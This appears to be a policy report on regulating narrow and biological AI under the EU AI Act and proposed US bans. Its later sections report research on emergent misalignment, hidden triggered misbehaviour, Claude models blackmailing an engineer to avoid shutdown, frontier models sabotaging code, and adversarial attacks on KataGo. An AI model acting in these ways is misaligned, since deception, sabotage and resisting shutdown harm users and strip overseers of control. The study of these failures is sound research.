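Hopkins (2025), in *Biological AI Is Slipping Through Europe's AI Law*, offers two ways to read the guidelines broadly enough to cover biological models. The first treats protein sequences as a language, since the guidelines never say the language must be human. This seems strained, since the Commission chose language partly because models can use it to communicate, and people don't communicate in amino acids. The second, better reading relies on the guidelines' exception for capable models that fail the test. The Commission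 could announce that breadth within biology qualifies a model for that exception.

Qureshi and colleagues set out four remedies, which the EU could combine:

1. The Commission reads the definition broadly, declares ESM3 general-purpose, and then uses its power under Article 51(1)(b) to designate the model as posing systemic risk. It can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel.
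2. The Commission rewrites its guidelines, either dropping the language condition or adding a test for generality within one field. It needs nobody else's agreement.
3. Legislators amend the Act so that the Commission can designate a dangerous model whether or not it is general-purpose.
4. The EU uses other laws, such as export controls, which don't currently list biological models, or the proposed Biotech Act.

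They think the first is the easiest in the short term and would like to combine it with the second. The second achieves little alone, because the safety duties depend on systemic risk, and no version of ESM3 was trained with close to the amount of compute at which the Act presumes that risk. The Commission would still have to designate ESM3 as a model with systemic risk, which requires finding that its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced general-purpose models. ESM3 may well be better than those models at designing proteins, but it is worse than all of them at practically everything else, and a developer contesting the designation would argue this first.

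The third remedy is slow, but it is the only change to the Act on this list that addresses the actual problem, a tool that performs one biological task dangerously well. The first two make the law fit ESM3 by stretching the word "general", but they don't address such a tool.

### Which ESM3 used 10²⁴ operations?

Qureshi and colleagues make one important mistake about the open version of ESM3, which they focus on because anyone can download it. They write that even this smallest version took 1.07 × 10²⁴ operations to train, ten times the Commission's threshold of 10²³ for general-purpose models, but the original ESM3 paper gives that figure for the largest version, which has 98 billion parameters.

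The supplement to the published version of the ESM3 paper settles the question. There, Hayes (2025) reports how much data each version saw and gives 6.72 × 10²⁰ operations for a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on 75 billion tokens. The open version is the same size but saw 300 billion tokens, four times as many, so it should have taken about four times the computation:

4 × 6.72 × 10²⁰ ≈ 2.7 × 10²¹

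Multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and the number of training tokens gives a rough estimate of the medium version's training compute. The same formula gives 1.06 × 10²⁴ operations for the large version, very close to the published number.

| Version of ESM3 | Parameters | Training tokens | Training compute | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 1.4 billion | 300 billion | about 2.7 × 10²¹ | Free to download |
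| Medium | 7 billion | 560 billion | about 2.4 × 10²² | Through the developer's servers |
| Large | 98 billion | 1.8 trillion | 1.07 × 10²⁴ | Through the developer's servers |

The open version is therefore about 37 times below the threshold. It also fails the Commission's language condition, so dropping that condition alone would not make the test cover it. The test would then cover the large version, which is about ten times above the threshold, but EvolutionaryScale already controls who can use that version and filters requests for safety.

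The broader argument still holds, since the Commission can designate a general-purpose model at any level of compute. Evo 2 also fits the original description better than ESM3. It has 40 billion parameters, was trained on 9.3 trillion tokens using roughly 2.2 × 10²⁴ operations, and is free to download. It would easily pass the Commission's test if not for the language condition.

### Why compute is a poor guide in biology

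The ESM models also show that compute is a poor guide to what a biological model can do. Hayes compared models by how well they predict which parts of a protein touch each other when it folds. The smallest ESM3 scored 0.76 and its predecessor, ESM2, scored 0.75, although ESM2 had used about 27 times as much computation. Within the ESM3 family, more computation helped, with the medium version scoring 0.82 and the large one 0.85. A compute threshold can therefore rank models of the same design and generation, but it is less reliable for comparing different designs, which a regulator has to do. EvolutionaryScale's *ESM Cambrian* describes a later family of protein models, none larger than 6 billion parameters, that match or beat far larger ones from the previous generation.

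Epoch AI, a research group that usually focuses on training compute, thinks biological models are limited more by the availability and quality of data than by computing power. It thinks compute may matter even less for the abilities most relevant to misuse. Biological models also come in many unrelated designs, some trained with as few as 10¹⁷ operations. A compute threshold low enough to include the small dangerous models would also include a great many harmless ones.

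### Safeguards in 1,196 models

Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 AI models relevant to biology, most of them released since September 2024. It checked the published papers for safeguards (such as filters or limits on who can use the model), a risk assessment before release, and tests of whether the model could do something dangerous.

| | Share of models |
|---|---|
| Any documented safeguard, all models | 3.2% |
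| Any documented safeguard, frontier language models | 95% |
| Any documented safeguard, all other models | 1.4% |
| Documented risk assessment before release | 2.5% |
| Documented tests for dangerous abilities | 2.3% |

These percentages amount to about 21 frontier language models with safeguards and about 17 others, out of more than 1,170. Evo 2 and the open ESM3 are among the 17. Their developers left certain viruses and other pathogens out of the training data, and when researchers prompted Evo 2 for viruses that infect humans, it produced only random DNA, according to BioNews' *Evo 2 marks first year*.

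The gap between 95% and 1.4% is only partly a fair criticism, because it compares a handful of products from rich companies under constant scrutiny with a large number of academic papers, most of which describe tools that nobody could use to hurt anyone. A model that predicts whether a drug will dissolve, for example, doesn't need a safeguard. The right denominator would be the number of dangerous models, which the survey doesn't count.

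Epoch AI used language models to pick out relevant papers from about 34,000 search results. It left out about 165 papers that had to be bought individually, and it has little information about what drug companies build for themselves. AI alone extracted the details for 1,124 of the models. People checked every entry where the AI reported a safeguard, which removes false positives but doesn't find safeguards that the AI overlooked or that developers never wrote about. The true share of models with safeguards is therefore probably somewhat above 3.2%, but it is unlikely to be high. An earlier survey in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found safeguards on 3% of 375 biological tools.

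Epoch AI also didn't judge whether the safeguards work, and warns that some are easy to remove from a model that anyone can download.

### The most worrying tools are a minority

RAND Europe, a research institute, and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, tried to find the tools that deserve attention. They collected 1,131 tools, narrowed them to 57 of the most advanced, and scored each on its potential for misuse and on how mature and available it was (Zakaria, 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*).

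| Rating | Tools | Share of the 57 |
|---|---|---|
| Red: action recommended | 13 | 23% |
| Amber: consider action | 15 | 26% |
| No immediate action required | 29 | 51% |

More than 60% of the red tools are open source. The 23% is the share of red ratings among tools the researchers had already picked out as advanced, not among all biological AI tools. The thirteen red tools make up about 1% of the 1,131 tools, but the researchers didn't score 1,074 of them, and some of those might also have rated red. The ratings are expert judgements about capability and access, not estimates of the chance of an attack.

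Even so, this result is more useful than the survey's to anyone writing a rule. If the worst risk comes from a dozen or so tools, a regulator could be strict with those and leave a thousand others alone. Those tools are hard to find, because neither size nor breadth distinguishes them. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* mentions that several red tools predict how viruses might change to escape immunity, which is a fairly specific task. A law that first tested whether a tool was general-purpose would probably exempt them. RAND is now building a continuously updated version of the index and a calculator that developers can use to rate their own models.

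### The dispute over real-world risk

All of this assumes that the tools would make an attack more likely or more deadly, but there is little direct evidence that they would. Peppin, Reuel and colleagues (2024), in *The Reality of AI and Biorisk*, reviewed the research and found no known case of anyone misusing a biological AI tool to cause real harm. They also found that much of the published work was speculative.

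Their main argument, which Wang and colleagues also make, is that a design alone is not enough for an attack. Peppin and colleagues add that people acquire the practical skill only by doing laboratory work, and that more novel designs take more skill, equipment and money. State weapons programmes with large budgets found it hard to produce organisms with the properties they wanted. The fluorescent protein illustrates the same difficulty in peaceful research. ESM3's developers had a well-equipped laboratory and no reason to hide, yet they needed two rounds of experiments to get one protein that worked well, and a protein is far simpler than a living pathogen.

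Peppin and colleagues also argue that the tools are less capable than they appear, because they learn patterns in data and incorporate little physics or chemistry. The data that would make them more dangerous is scarce and often private. Their review is two years old, but *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, still found that the models had limited ability to predict how a pathogen causes disease. Steph Guerra, who led RAND's August 2026 roadmap on AI and biological weapons, said that "most dangerous thresholds have not yet been crossed", but added that capabilities were advancing very fast (Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026)).

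Qureshi and colleagues reply that a tool doesn't have to solve the whole problem to matter. They divide an attack into seven steps, from the intention to the release, and judge that ESM3 could plausibly make four of them easier. Some invented numbers show why that might be serious. If an attacker has an even chance at each step, the chance of completing all seven is:

0.5⁷ ≈ 0.8%, or 1 in 128

Now suppose a tool raises the odds at four of the steps from 50% to 75%:

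0.75⁴ × 0.5³ ≈ 4%, or 1 in 25

Modest help at several steps makes success five times as likely. But if one of the other three steps has only a 1-in-1,000 chance of success, perhaps because it requires laboratory work that almost nobody can do, the same fivefold increase only raises the overall chance from about 1 in 64,000 to about 1 in 13,000, which is still very low for any one attacker. So the two sides could agree about what ESM3 does and disagree about the hardest remaining step. Peppin and colleagues want more research on that step. Qureshi and colleagues concede that their ratings are subjective and that their model combines the practical barriers into a single step.

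Exercises can't settle this either. NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, led experts through a fictional pandemic that began with misuse of AI, and the experts found the scenario plausible enough to call for action now. The exercise shows what worries them, and they may be right, but it doesn't show how likely such a pandemic is.

Peppin and colleagues think the evidence doesn't yet justify much of the alarm, but they still recommend paying more attention to models built or fine-tuned for biology, and less to general-purpose models as a whole. In their view, a danger would most likely show up in the narrow tools.

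### Costs for academic laboratories

Universities build the vast majority of the models in Epoch AI's survey. OpenAI can employ a team to evaluate its models and report incidents, but a professor with three doctoral students can't. Strict duties might stop such groups from releasing anything, which would slow useful work, including work on vaccines. Halstead adds that developers are scattered over many countries and could move to avoid a rule.

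Hopkins answers that the strictest duties in the EU would apply only to the most powerful models, and that the Act exempts models developed solely for scientific research. The exemption protects many academic groups, but it's awkward because a model's danger doesn't depend on whether its developer wanted to publish a paper or make money. Academic groups are also the most likely to give their models away.

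Biological design models are also harder to test for safety than chatbots. A company that tests a chatbot mostly wants to know whether it will repeat dangerous facts that experts already have. Hopkins (2025) points out in *Governance Challenges of Biological AI Models* that testing a design model means checking whether it can produce dangerous knowledge that nobody has. If it can, the test itself creates the hazard. Confirming the result could take laboratory work, which carries its own risk of an accident. A model's risk may also appear only when someone combines it with other models, so testing it alone could miss the danger.

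This weakens the usual argument for requiring less evidence about narrow systems, that they are easy to test. Developers can test a credit-scoring model on 30,000 old applications without hurting anyone, but tests of a biological model become more dangerous as they become more realistic. Halstead proposes instead that governments review what researchers have already published about each tool, much as the risk index did. Such a review is cheap and safe, and the government does the work instead of the laboratory. But it generally happens after release, when it is too late to take back a model that people have downloaded.

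### Thresholds and designation

The United States briefly had a separate rule for biological models. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on a model if its training took more than 10²⁶ operations, but lowered the threshold to 10²³ for models trained primarily on biological sequence data. Those developers had to describe their plans and how they managed the risks, including how they protected the model from theft. The order didn't require them to make the model safe or to withhold an unsafe one. Halstead counted three publicly known models above the lower threshold in 2024, including ESM3. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025, a month before Evo 2 came out.

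That rule applied whether or not a model was general, which was its great advantage over the EU's approach. It still depended on compute, and Peppin and colleagues point out that developers can easily manipulate a definition based on the share of biological data in the training set. The table compares what different triggers cover. The last column is for a hypothetical tool that does one risky task and took little computation to train.

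| Trigger | ESM3 large | ESM3 open | Evo 2 | Small single-task tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU indicative test today | No | No | No | No |
| EU test without the language condition | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| US biological threshold of 2023 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| EU designation, if biology alone can be general | Possible | Possible | Possible | No |
| EU designation without the need to be general | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible |

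Only the last of these could cover the kind of tool Newsom warned about. It would also give the Commission a lot of discretion, and academics would want to know in advance what it was looking for. A published list of dangerous capabilities would help with that, if officials could write one without giving attackers a guide. Hopkins suggests keeping numbers out of statutes and in regulations, which governments can update much faster.

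### Controls on data, access and DNA orders

If data limits these models more than computation does, then controlling a small amount of especially hazardous data might achieve more than any threshold on computation. The developers of Evo 2 and the open ESM3 voluntarily excluded such data from training. This makes the models less useful for studying the excluded pathogens, which are the ones that vaccine researchers care about most.

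Developers can also control access by keeping a model on their own servers, as EvolutionaryScale does with the larger versions of ESM3. This lets them see what users request and cut off access. Only 3.8% of the models in Epoch AI's survey are available solely this way. Biologists have a strong tradition of sharing their work, partly because other scientists need to check their results, and a small laboratory may be unable to afford to run a service for outside users. Requiring controlled access for the red tools alone would be much easier to defend than requiring it for all tools. Guerra made a similar distinction when she told Axios that companies' private tools and data worry her less than open ones from universities and research institutes.

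The other option is to intervene when a design is made into something physical. Many laboratories order custom DNA from manufacturers, some of which screen orders for dangerous sequences. In 2024 the White House published screening guidelines and told federal funding agencies to require grant recipients to buy only from companies that followed them. Halstead wanted to make screening compulsory for all virus research, however it was funded, and reported that many developers of biological tools supported the idea.

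Screening applies equally to designs from ESM3, a chatbot or an unaided attacker, so it doesn't require deciding whether a model is narrow. It places little burden on academic modellers and works at the stage that Peppin and colleagues consider the real obstacle. It also matters today, because thousands of people can already build a virus without AI. Halstead's main reservation is that screening checks orders against known threats, so screeners will have to keep improving their methods as design tools get better at producing novel designs.

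## When training on a narrow task changes behaviour elsewhere

A general language model fine-tuned for one job can go wrong in subjects unrelated to that job, whereas any danger from a biological design model is confined to biology. Betley, Warncke and colleagues first reported the best-known case in February 2025 and describe it in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (2026).

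They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with programming. In every example the reply was a piece of code with a security hole, and nothing in the reply mentioned the hole. The fine-tuned model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time, as one would expect. But it also wrote that AIs should enslave humans, praised Nazi ideology and gave illegal advice, all in answer to harmless questions that weren't about programming. The researchers call this emergent misalignment. ("Misaligned" here means harmful in ways that the developer didn't intend.)

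On eight test questions, 20% of the fine-tuned model's answers were misaligned, while the original GPT-4o gave none. For the newer GPT-4.1, the rate was about 50%. These figures probably overstate the general rate, because the researchers picked the eight questions after seeing which ones produced interesting answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) point out in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* that the rate was 6% on 48 questions the researchers had fixed in advance. Even 6% would be far too high for a product on sale.

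Betley and colleagues also trained three comparison models. One learned from secure code written for the same requests. Another learned from the same insecure code, but the user had asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The third learned to comply with harmful requests. None showed the same broad misbehaviour. The original insecure-code model still usually refused openly harmful requests, so it hadn't simply lost its safety training.

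Since the teaching version learned from identical code, the code alone can't be the cause. Betley and colleagues suggest that the model learns the intention its examples imply. A programmer who supplies faulty code for a lesson is being helpful, but one who hands it over without mentioning the fault is careless or hostile. A model trained on thousands of examples of the second kind may learn to act as a hostile assistant in general.

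### Features behind the effect

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) looked for this hostile character inside the model. They first showed that emergent misalignment isn't specific to training on code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of advice made the model broadly misaligned. When a user asked for ways to make money quickly, the version trained on bad car advice listed robbing a bank first.

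They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks the activity inside a model into many separate patterns, called features. Many features correspond to a recognisable kind of text. The team picked the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after the bad fine-tuning, and turned each of them up in the original GPT-4o. Ten had a strong effect, and the strongest came from one they named the "toxic persona". Turning it up made the original model misbehave. They could also make the misaligned versions behave by turning it down.

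Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found related features in four open models. Turning up a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time. They also searched a million web documents for text that matched these features and found stories about villains and domination. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features weaken during the same fine-tuning, and that turning them back up can realign the model.

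If this account is right, GPT-4o had already learned about villains from the web, and fine-tuning on the 6,000 examples made that knowledge more active rather than teaching it to be a villain. A credit-scoring model isn't trained on stories, so it has no villain character for fine-tuning to bring out.

The evidence for this account is mixed. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) describes earlier work that found similar internal patterns in separately fine-tuned models, but *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found only limited evidence of a stable internal signature. It also found that the behaviour was brittle. A handful of good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model almost at once, but much of this effect came from a difference in reply length. Once the researchers evened out the lengths, they could repeatedly move models into and out of misalignment.

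### How many models it affects

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the result in GPT-4o and then trained 12 open models on insecure code, twice each with different random seeds. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, became misaligned both times. Both were among the largest, and no model under 200 billion parameters was affected consistently. Training on bad medical advice made all 12 models worse. Some of that is unsurprising, because the test included questions about people's safety, which is close to what the medical examples had taught the models to get wrong.

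The largest comparison of training data so far is a benchmark called EMERGE. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 sets of bad examples and tested each for eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They score a model by how much of its remaining room to get worse it has used up. If a model gave bad answers 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 40% afterwards, its score is:

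(0.4 − 0.2) ÷ (1 − 0.2) = 0.25

| Model | Parameters | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Ministral 3 | 14 billion | 0.565 |
| Llama 3.3 | 70 billion | 0.306 |
| Qwen3 | 8 billion | 0.236 |
| Gemma 3 | 12 billion | 0.220 |
| Gemma 3 | 4 billion | 0.217 |
| Qwen3 | 32 billion | 0.197 |
| Gemma 4 | 31 billion | 0.079 |
| Qwen3.8 | 27 billion | 0.001 |

Domingues and colleagues found no clear relationship with model size. This doesn't refute Schreiber and Goldstein's correlation, which depends on models above 200 billion parameters, because EMERGE includes none that large. But it is a reason not to assume that small models are safe. Ministral 3 did worst, although it also lost almost seven percentage points of general capability, so some of its bad answers may reflect incompetence.

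The two newest models did best, which could mean that developers have made recent models harder to corrupt. But Qwen3.8 may have done well because the training didn't change it much. It has an unusual design, and the fine-tuning method adjusted the attention mechanism (the part that relates words to one another) in only 16 of its 64 layers. None of these studies fine-tuned the leading closed models of late 2026, so it is unclear how far the effect holds for them.

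EMERGE also exposes a weakness in the original test, Betley and colleagues' eight questions. Averaged over the eight models, training on insecure code produced no misaligned answers to those questions, but it did make the models more discriminatory. A company that ran only the original test would have missed the increase in discrimination.

### Remedies that hide the problem

On the usual tests, the effect is fairly easy to prevent or reverse. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues removed it with 200 examples of good behaviour. Schreiber and Goldstein found that models mostly learn to write insecure code first and become misaligned later. In five of the seven cases where training on code misaligned an open model, stopping early would have avoided the misalignment and kept at least 90% of the skill. Betley and colleagues had doubted that early stopping would work, based on one 32-billion-parameter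 model. A firm that fine-tunes through OpenAI's service can't inspect the model halfway, but training GPT-4o much more gently removed about three-quarters of the misalignment. *In-Training Defenses Against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* studies four safeguards that a company selling fine-tuning could build into its service.

Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found in *Conditional misalignment* that some remedies leave misalignment that ordinary tests miss. In one experiment, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on recipes, where the fish recipes contained a poisonous ingredient and the others were normal. The model gave no misaligned answers to ordinary questions, but when a user was bored on a fishing trip instead of a road trip, 8.7% of its answers were misaligned.

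| Fine-tuning | Ordinary questions | Questions that resemble the bad examples |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o: 20% poisoned fish recipes, 80% normal recipes | 0% | 8.7% (the fishing-trip question) |
| GPT-4o: 20% insecure code, 80% harmless chat | Under 0.4% | 22.3% |
| GPT-4o: insecure code first, then 10,000 harmless chats | Near 0% | 0.41% |
| GPT-4.1: insecure code requested for teaching | Near 0% | 7.1% |

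In the second and third rows, the test questions resemble the training examples only in asking for the answer inside a snippet of Python code. The last row shows one of the original comparison models, which had seemed harmless. When Dubiński and colleagues worded the test questions like a teacher's request, GPT-4.1 misbehaved, though GPT-4o hardly did. The intention behind the training examples still seems to matter, but a harmless intention protects a model less than the first experiments suggested.

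Such a fault is hard to find by chance. Suppose one question in 200 contains the cue, and the model misbehaves on 7.1% of those, or about one question in 2,800 overall. By the rule of three, a tester who doesn't know the cue needs about 8,500 questions for a 95% chance of seeing even one bad answer, while a tester who knows it and puts it in every question needs 41. A company that fine-tunes a model should therefore at least test it with prompts that resemble its own training data. This is cheap, and a standard safety test bought from someone else won't include such prompts.

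### When safety training spreads too little

Narrow training can also change behaviour too little. In Anthropic's tests, older Claude models faced fictional dilemmas, such as learning that an engineer who was about to shut them down was having an affair. Some versions resorted to blackmail. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that training the model on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well barely helped.

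| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour in the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same, with reasons | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

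The last kind of training looks least like the tests. A person asks for help with an awkward ethical problem, the AI talks it through, and nobody threatens to shut anything down. Yet it matched the best of the test-like data with about a twenty-eighth of the text. The resulting model also did best on a separate, broader audit, which the test-like training had not improved. Claude Sonnet 4.5, an actual product that Anthropic trained partly on test-like dilemmas, almost never resorted to blackmail in the tests, but it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations far more often than the later Claude Opus 4.5. (The two products differ in other ways too.)

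These are one company's results on its own older models. Kutasov and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the methods work, or whether they will keep working as models become more capable. The problem persists. Anthropic (2026) ran new simulations in the summer on models from six developers, and its research blog describes cases in which frontier models sabotaged code and assisted fraud.

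A few thousand examples about code changed what one model said about marriage and politics, while ten thousand near-copies of a test hardly changed another model's behaviour on that test. Language models may generalise more from the character that training examples imply than from the actions they show. That would explain both results, but it is a guess and would be hard to turn into a rule. For now, nobody can reliably predict from a set of training examples how far its effects will reach.

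### Systems trained from scratch on one task

Narrow systems also surprise their developers. KataGo is a program that learned to play the board game Go mostly by playing against itself, and it is far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023) describes a second program that researchers trained only to beat KataGo. This program won more than 97% of its games against KataGo, though it was poor at ordinary Go. It lured KataGo into building a large ring of stones and then surrounded the ring, and KataGo did not respond until it was too late to save the stones. Kellin Pelrine, one of the researchers and a strong amateur player, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help against a KataGo-based program.

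The fault was hard to fix. In 2024, a team that included some of the same researchers tested three defences: training on examples of the trap, training against a succession of new attackers, and using a different network design. Newly trained attackers still won roughly 80% to 90% of games against each defended system.

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character runs through obstacles to reach a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an AI agent on levels where the coin was always at the far right. When they put the coin somewhere else, the agent often ran past it to the right-hand end, dodging obstacles as skilfully as before. Getting the coin and going right had earned the same reward during training, and the agent had learned to go right rather than to get the coin.

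More tests of the usual kind would not have revealed either fault. KataGo had played enormous numbers of games, and the CoinRun agent did very well on levels like those it had trained on. The case for requiring less evidence for a narrow system therefore assumes that conditions won't change and that nobody is trying to defeat the system, but people try to defeat a bank's fraud detector every day.

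But KataGo's failures were confined to Go. Its only output is a move on the board, so the worst it can do is lose. That confinement may offer little reassurance when the task is driving a car or spotting sepsis, where an error can kill someone, but testers still know to look for failures within the task.

### Narrow models and narrow products

KataGo and the credit-scoring model are narrow models, because they can't do anything except their task. The railway's ticket chatbot is a narrow product. Its owner offers it for one task, but the language model underneath can still write code or discuss drug doses, and it may have faults that its owner has never seen. (The same goes for a car whose driving software comes from a general model.)

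Suppose the railway fine-tunes its chatbot on old conversations in which staff talked passengers out of refunds that the company owed them. The railway would see this as ordinary customer-service data, but it may closely resemble the bad advice in OpenAI's experiments, since the assistant is quietly working against the person it is supposed to help. The chatbot might then mislead passengers about other things, such as whether it is safe to cross the track. Nobody has tested this, and many models would probably be unaffected. But if a chatbot did start misleading passengers, blocking topics other than trains wouldn't help, because passengers would be asking about trains. The work on conditional misalignment suggests that bad answers are most likely when questions resemble the training data, and a ticket chatbot gets such questions all day. The EU's rule on modified models wouldn't catch the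 change either, since it depends only on how much computation the fine-tuning used.

What could the railway show a regulator to prove that its product really is narrow?

The most convincing evidence would be a hard limit on the chatbot's output. The language model could read each question and pick one of 60 answers prewritten by staff, which ordinary software would then display. Passengers could see only those 60 texts, whatever happened inside the model, and a lawyer could read them all in an afternoon. The remaining risk is that the model picks the wrong answer, which the railway can measure in much the same way that a bank measures a credit scorer's errors. The drawback is that the chatbot would be clumsier and couldn't deal with unusual journeys.

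A filter that rejects off-topic questions but lets the model write its own replies is much weaker evidence. The filter will make some errors, which skilled attackers will try to exploit, and it doesn't stop the model from answering a question about tickets badly. The product's connections to other systems also matter. A chatbot that can issue refunds or open customer accounts can do more harm than one that only displays text, even if both answer the same questions.

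The railway might instead say that the model has lost its other abilities. A regulator would then need to tell whether the model can't do something or just declines to. Training a model to refuse questions about explosives leaves the knowledge in place, and a clever prompt or a little more fine-tuning may bring it out. A better test is whether someone trying hard can restore the ability. Anthropic has studied a way of building models that might pass this test, by keeping hazardous knowledge in separate modules that the developer can switch off. This suits a definite body of knowledge, such as virology, but it is harder to see how it would deal with a tendency to mislead people, which isn't confined to one subject.

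Finally, the railway could use distillation to train a small model that imitates the large one only on ticket questions. The result could be close to a narrow model, and it would be cheaper to run. But small size alone is weak evidence of narrowness, as Ministral 3's result shows. Schreiber and Goldstein also cite evidence that misalignment can pass from one model to another through distillation. The railway would have to test the small model directly, by asking it to write a program, translate a letter or work out a dose. Nonsense answers would be good evidence that the model is narrow, but a polite reply that it can only help with tickets would be very weak evidence.

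Most of this evidence also goes out of date when the supplier releases a new version of the language model. The railway then has to repeat its tests of the model's abilities and misbehaviour. If it uses the list of 60 answers, it only has to check again that the model picks the right one.

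## Proposals to ban superintelligence and keep narrow AI legal

Several recent proposals would ban the most capable general AI systems while leaving most narrow ones legal. A developer whose model turns out to be general has extra duties under the EU AI Act, but could go to prison under a bill now before the US Senate. The proposals target superintelligence, which usually means AI that outperforms the best humans in nearly every kind of thinking, as Scientific American's *Are We Seeing the First Steps Toward AI Superintelligence?* explains. A law banning superintelligence needs a more exact definition and has to take effect before anyone builds it.

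### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September. Sanders was the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026). A British bill has the same aim, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

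Sanders and Casar, in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, their official summary from early September, define artificial superintelligence in two ways:

- AI that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so.
- AI capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

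The bill would also pause work on "advanced AI". The September summary does not define the term, but *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators* (Stan, 2026) reports that a later section-by-section summary defines it as systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations. The pause would start immediately and end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had enough staff and clear rules. Companies would then need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. The ban on superintelligence would be permanent. People who violated it would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face dissolution.

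Some employees of leading AI companies support the bill, but it was unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, according to Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026). The bill also departs from the approach favoured by the G20 countries. At a meeting that began two days before the announcement, they endorsed principles that advise against new AI regulators and favour existing rules for each sector, Forkast reports.

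### Whether today's models already qualify

The first part of the definition changed during September. According to Stan, the introduced text covers a system that beats human cognitive performance in most domains or tasks. The earlier version also covered systems that only matched humans, and it said "a broad range" instead of "most". Aspen Digital's handbook of legal definitions, *Defining Technologies of our Time AI 2026* (2026), warns that changing a few words can substantially alter a law's reach.

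Suppose a model outperforms a typical adult in eight of ten equally important fields, a typical specialist in five, and the best human in two.

| Wording | Compared with a typical adult | Compared with a typical specialist | Compared with the best human |
|---|---|---|---|
| September summary: matches or exceeds humans in a broad range of fields | Illegal | Probably illegal | Probably legal |
| Introduced bill: exceeds humans in most fields | Illegal | Legal | Legal |

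Sanders and Casar don't specify in their summary which humans to compare with, and the answer decides the case.

The leading models of late 2026 easily beat a typical adult at mathematics, programming and translation. On the day Sanders announced the bill, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could count as artificial general intelligence. Brockman has a commercial reason to say so, but the claim is no longer absurd. Today's best models very probably qualify under the September wording. Under the wording of the bill as introduced, they qualify if they are compared with ordinary adults, but may not if they are compared with specialists.

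Today's AI systems would fall short of the usual definition of superintelligence. Bello (2026) argues in *Canada and Europe Need a Way to See the AI They Cannot Access* that current systems are not yet "smarter than humans across the board", a phrase from the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio.

A court would have trouble deciding from test scores whether such a ban covers a particular AI. Models' results on the tests in *A Definition of AGI* are highly uneven, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #64*. *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* adds that an AI can fail an easy task and still have general intelligence, or do brilliantly on one kind of test without having it. Testers can also disagree about a single ability. Bello recounts that researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai found that models from Meta and Alibaba had crossed a "red line" by copying themselves.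 Shanghai AI Laboratory later tested the same models and found that none had.

### What the bill would do to narrow AI

The official summary of Casar and Sanders's bill to ban superintelligence contains no exemption for narrow AI. Casar told reporters that the bill wouldn't pause all AI systems and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). But most narrow systems would stay legal only because they fall outside the bill's definitions, and those definitions would cover some narrow systems.

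The compute threshold for the pause has the same fault as SB 1047's, since it would cover a large enough weather model.

A separate part of the bill goes much further and would ban any system with even one of six "superintelligence precursor characteristics", defined as traits that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) quotes the first as "the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate" AI research. Others include circumventing restrictions to hack computers, helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying the system's own functions. Nobody could develop, possess, fund or deploy such a system, even inside a company.

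None of these traits depends on breadth or training compute, so the list could cover a small model that designs toxins, which California's and the EU's definitions of general models miss. It could also cover harmless programs. In 2019 the poker program Pluribus beat professional players partly by bluffing, which is a form of deception. A bank's fraud detector that retrains itself every night arguably modifies its own functions. A court would probably find that neither trait could lead to superintelligence in those programs, but a developer facing 20 years in prison might not want to rely on that. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones, according to Reason.

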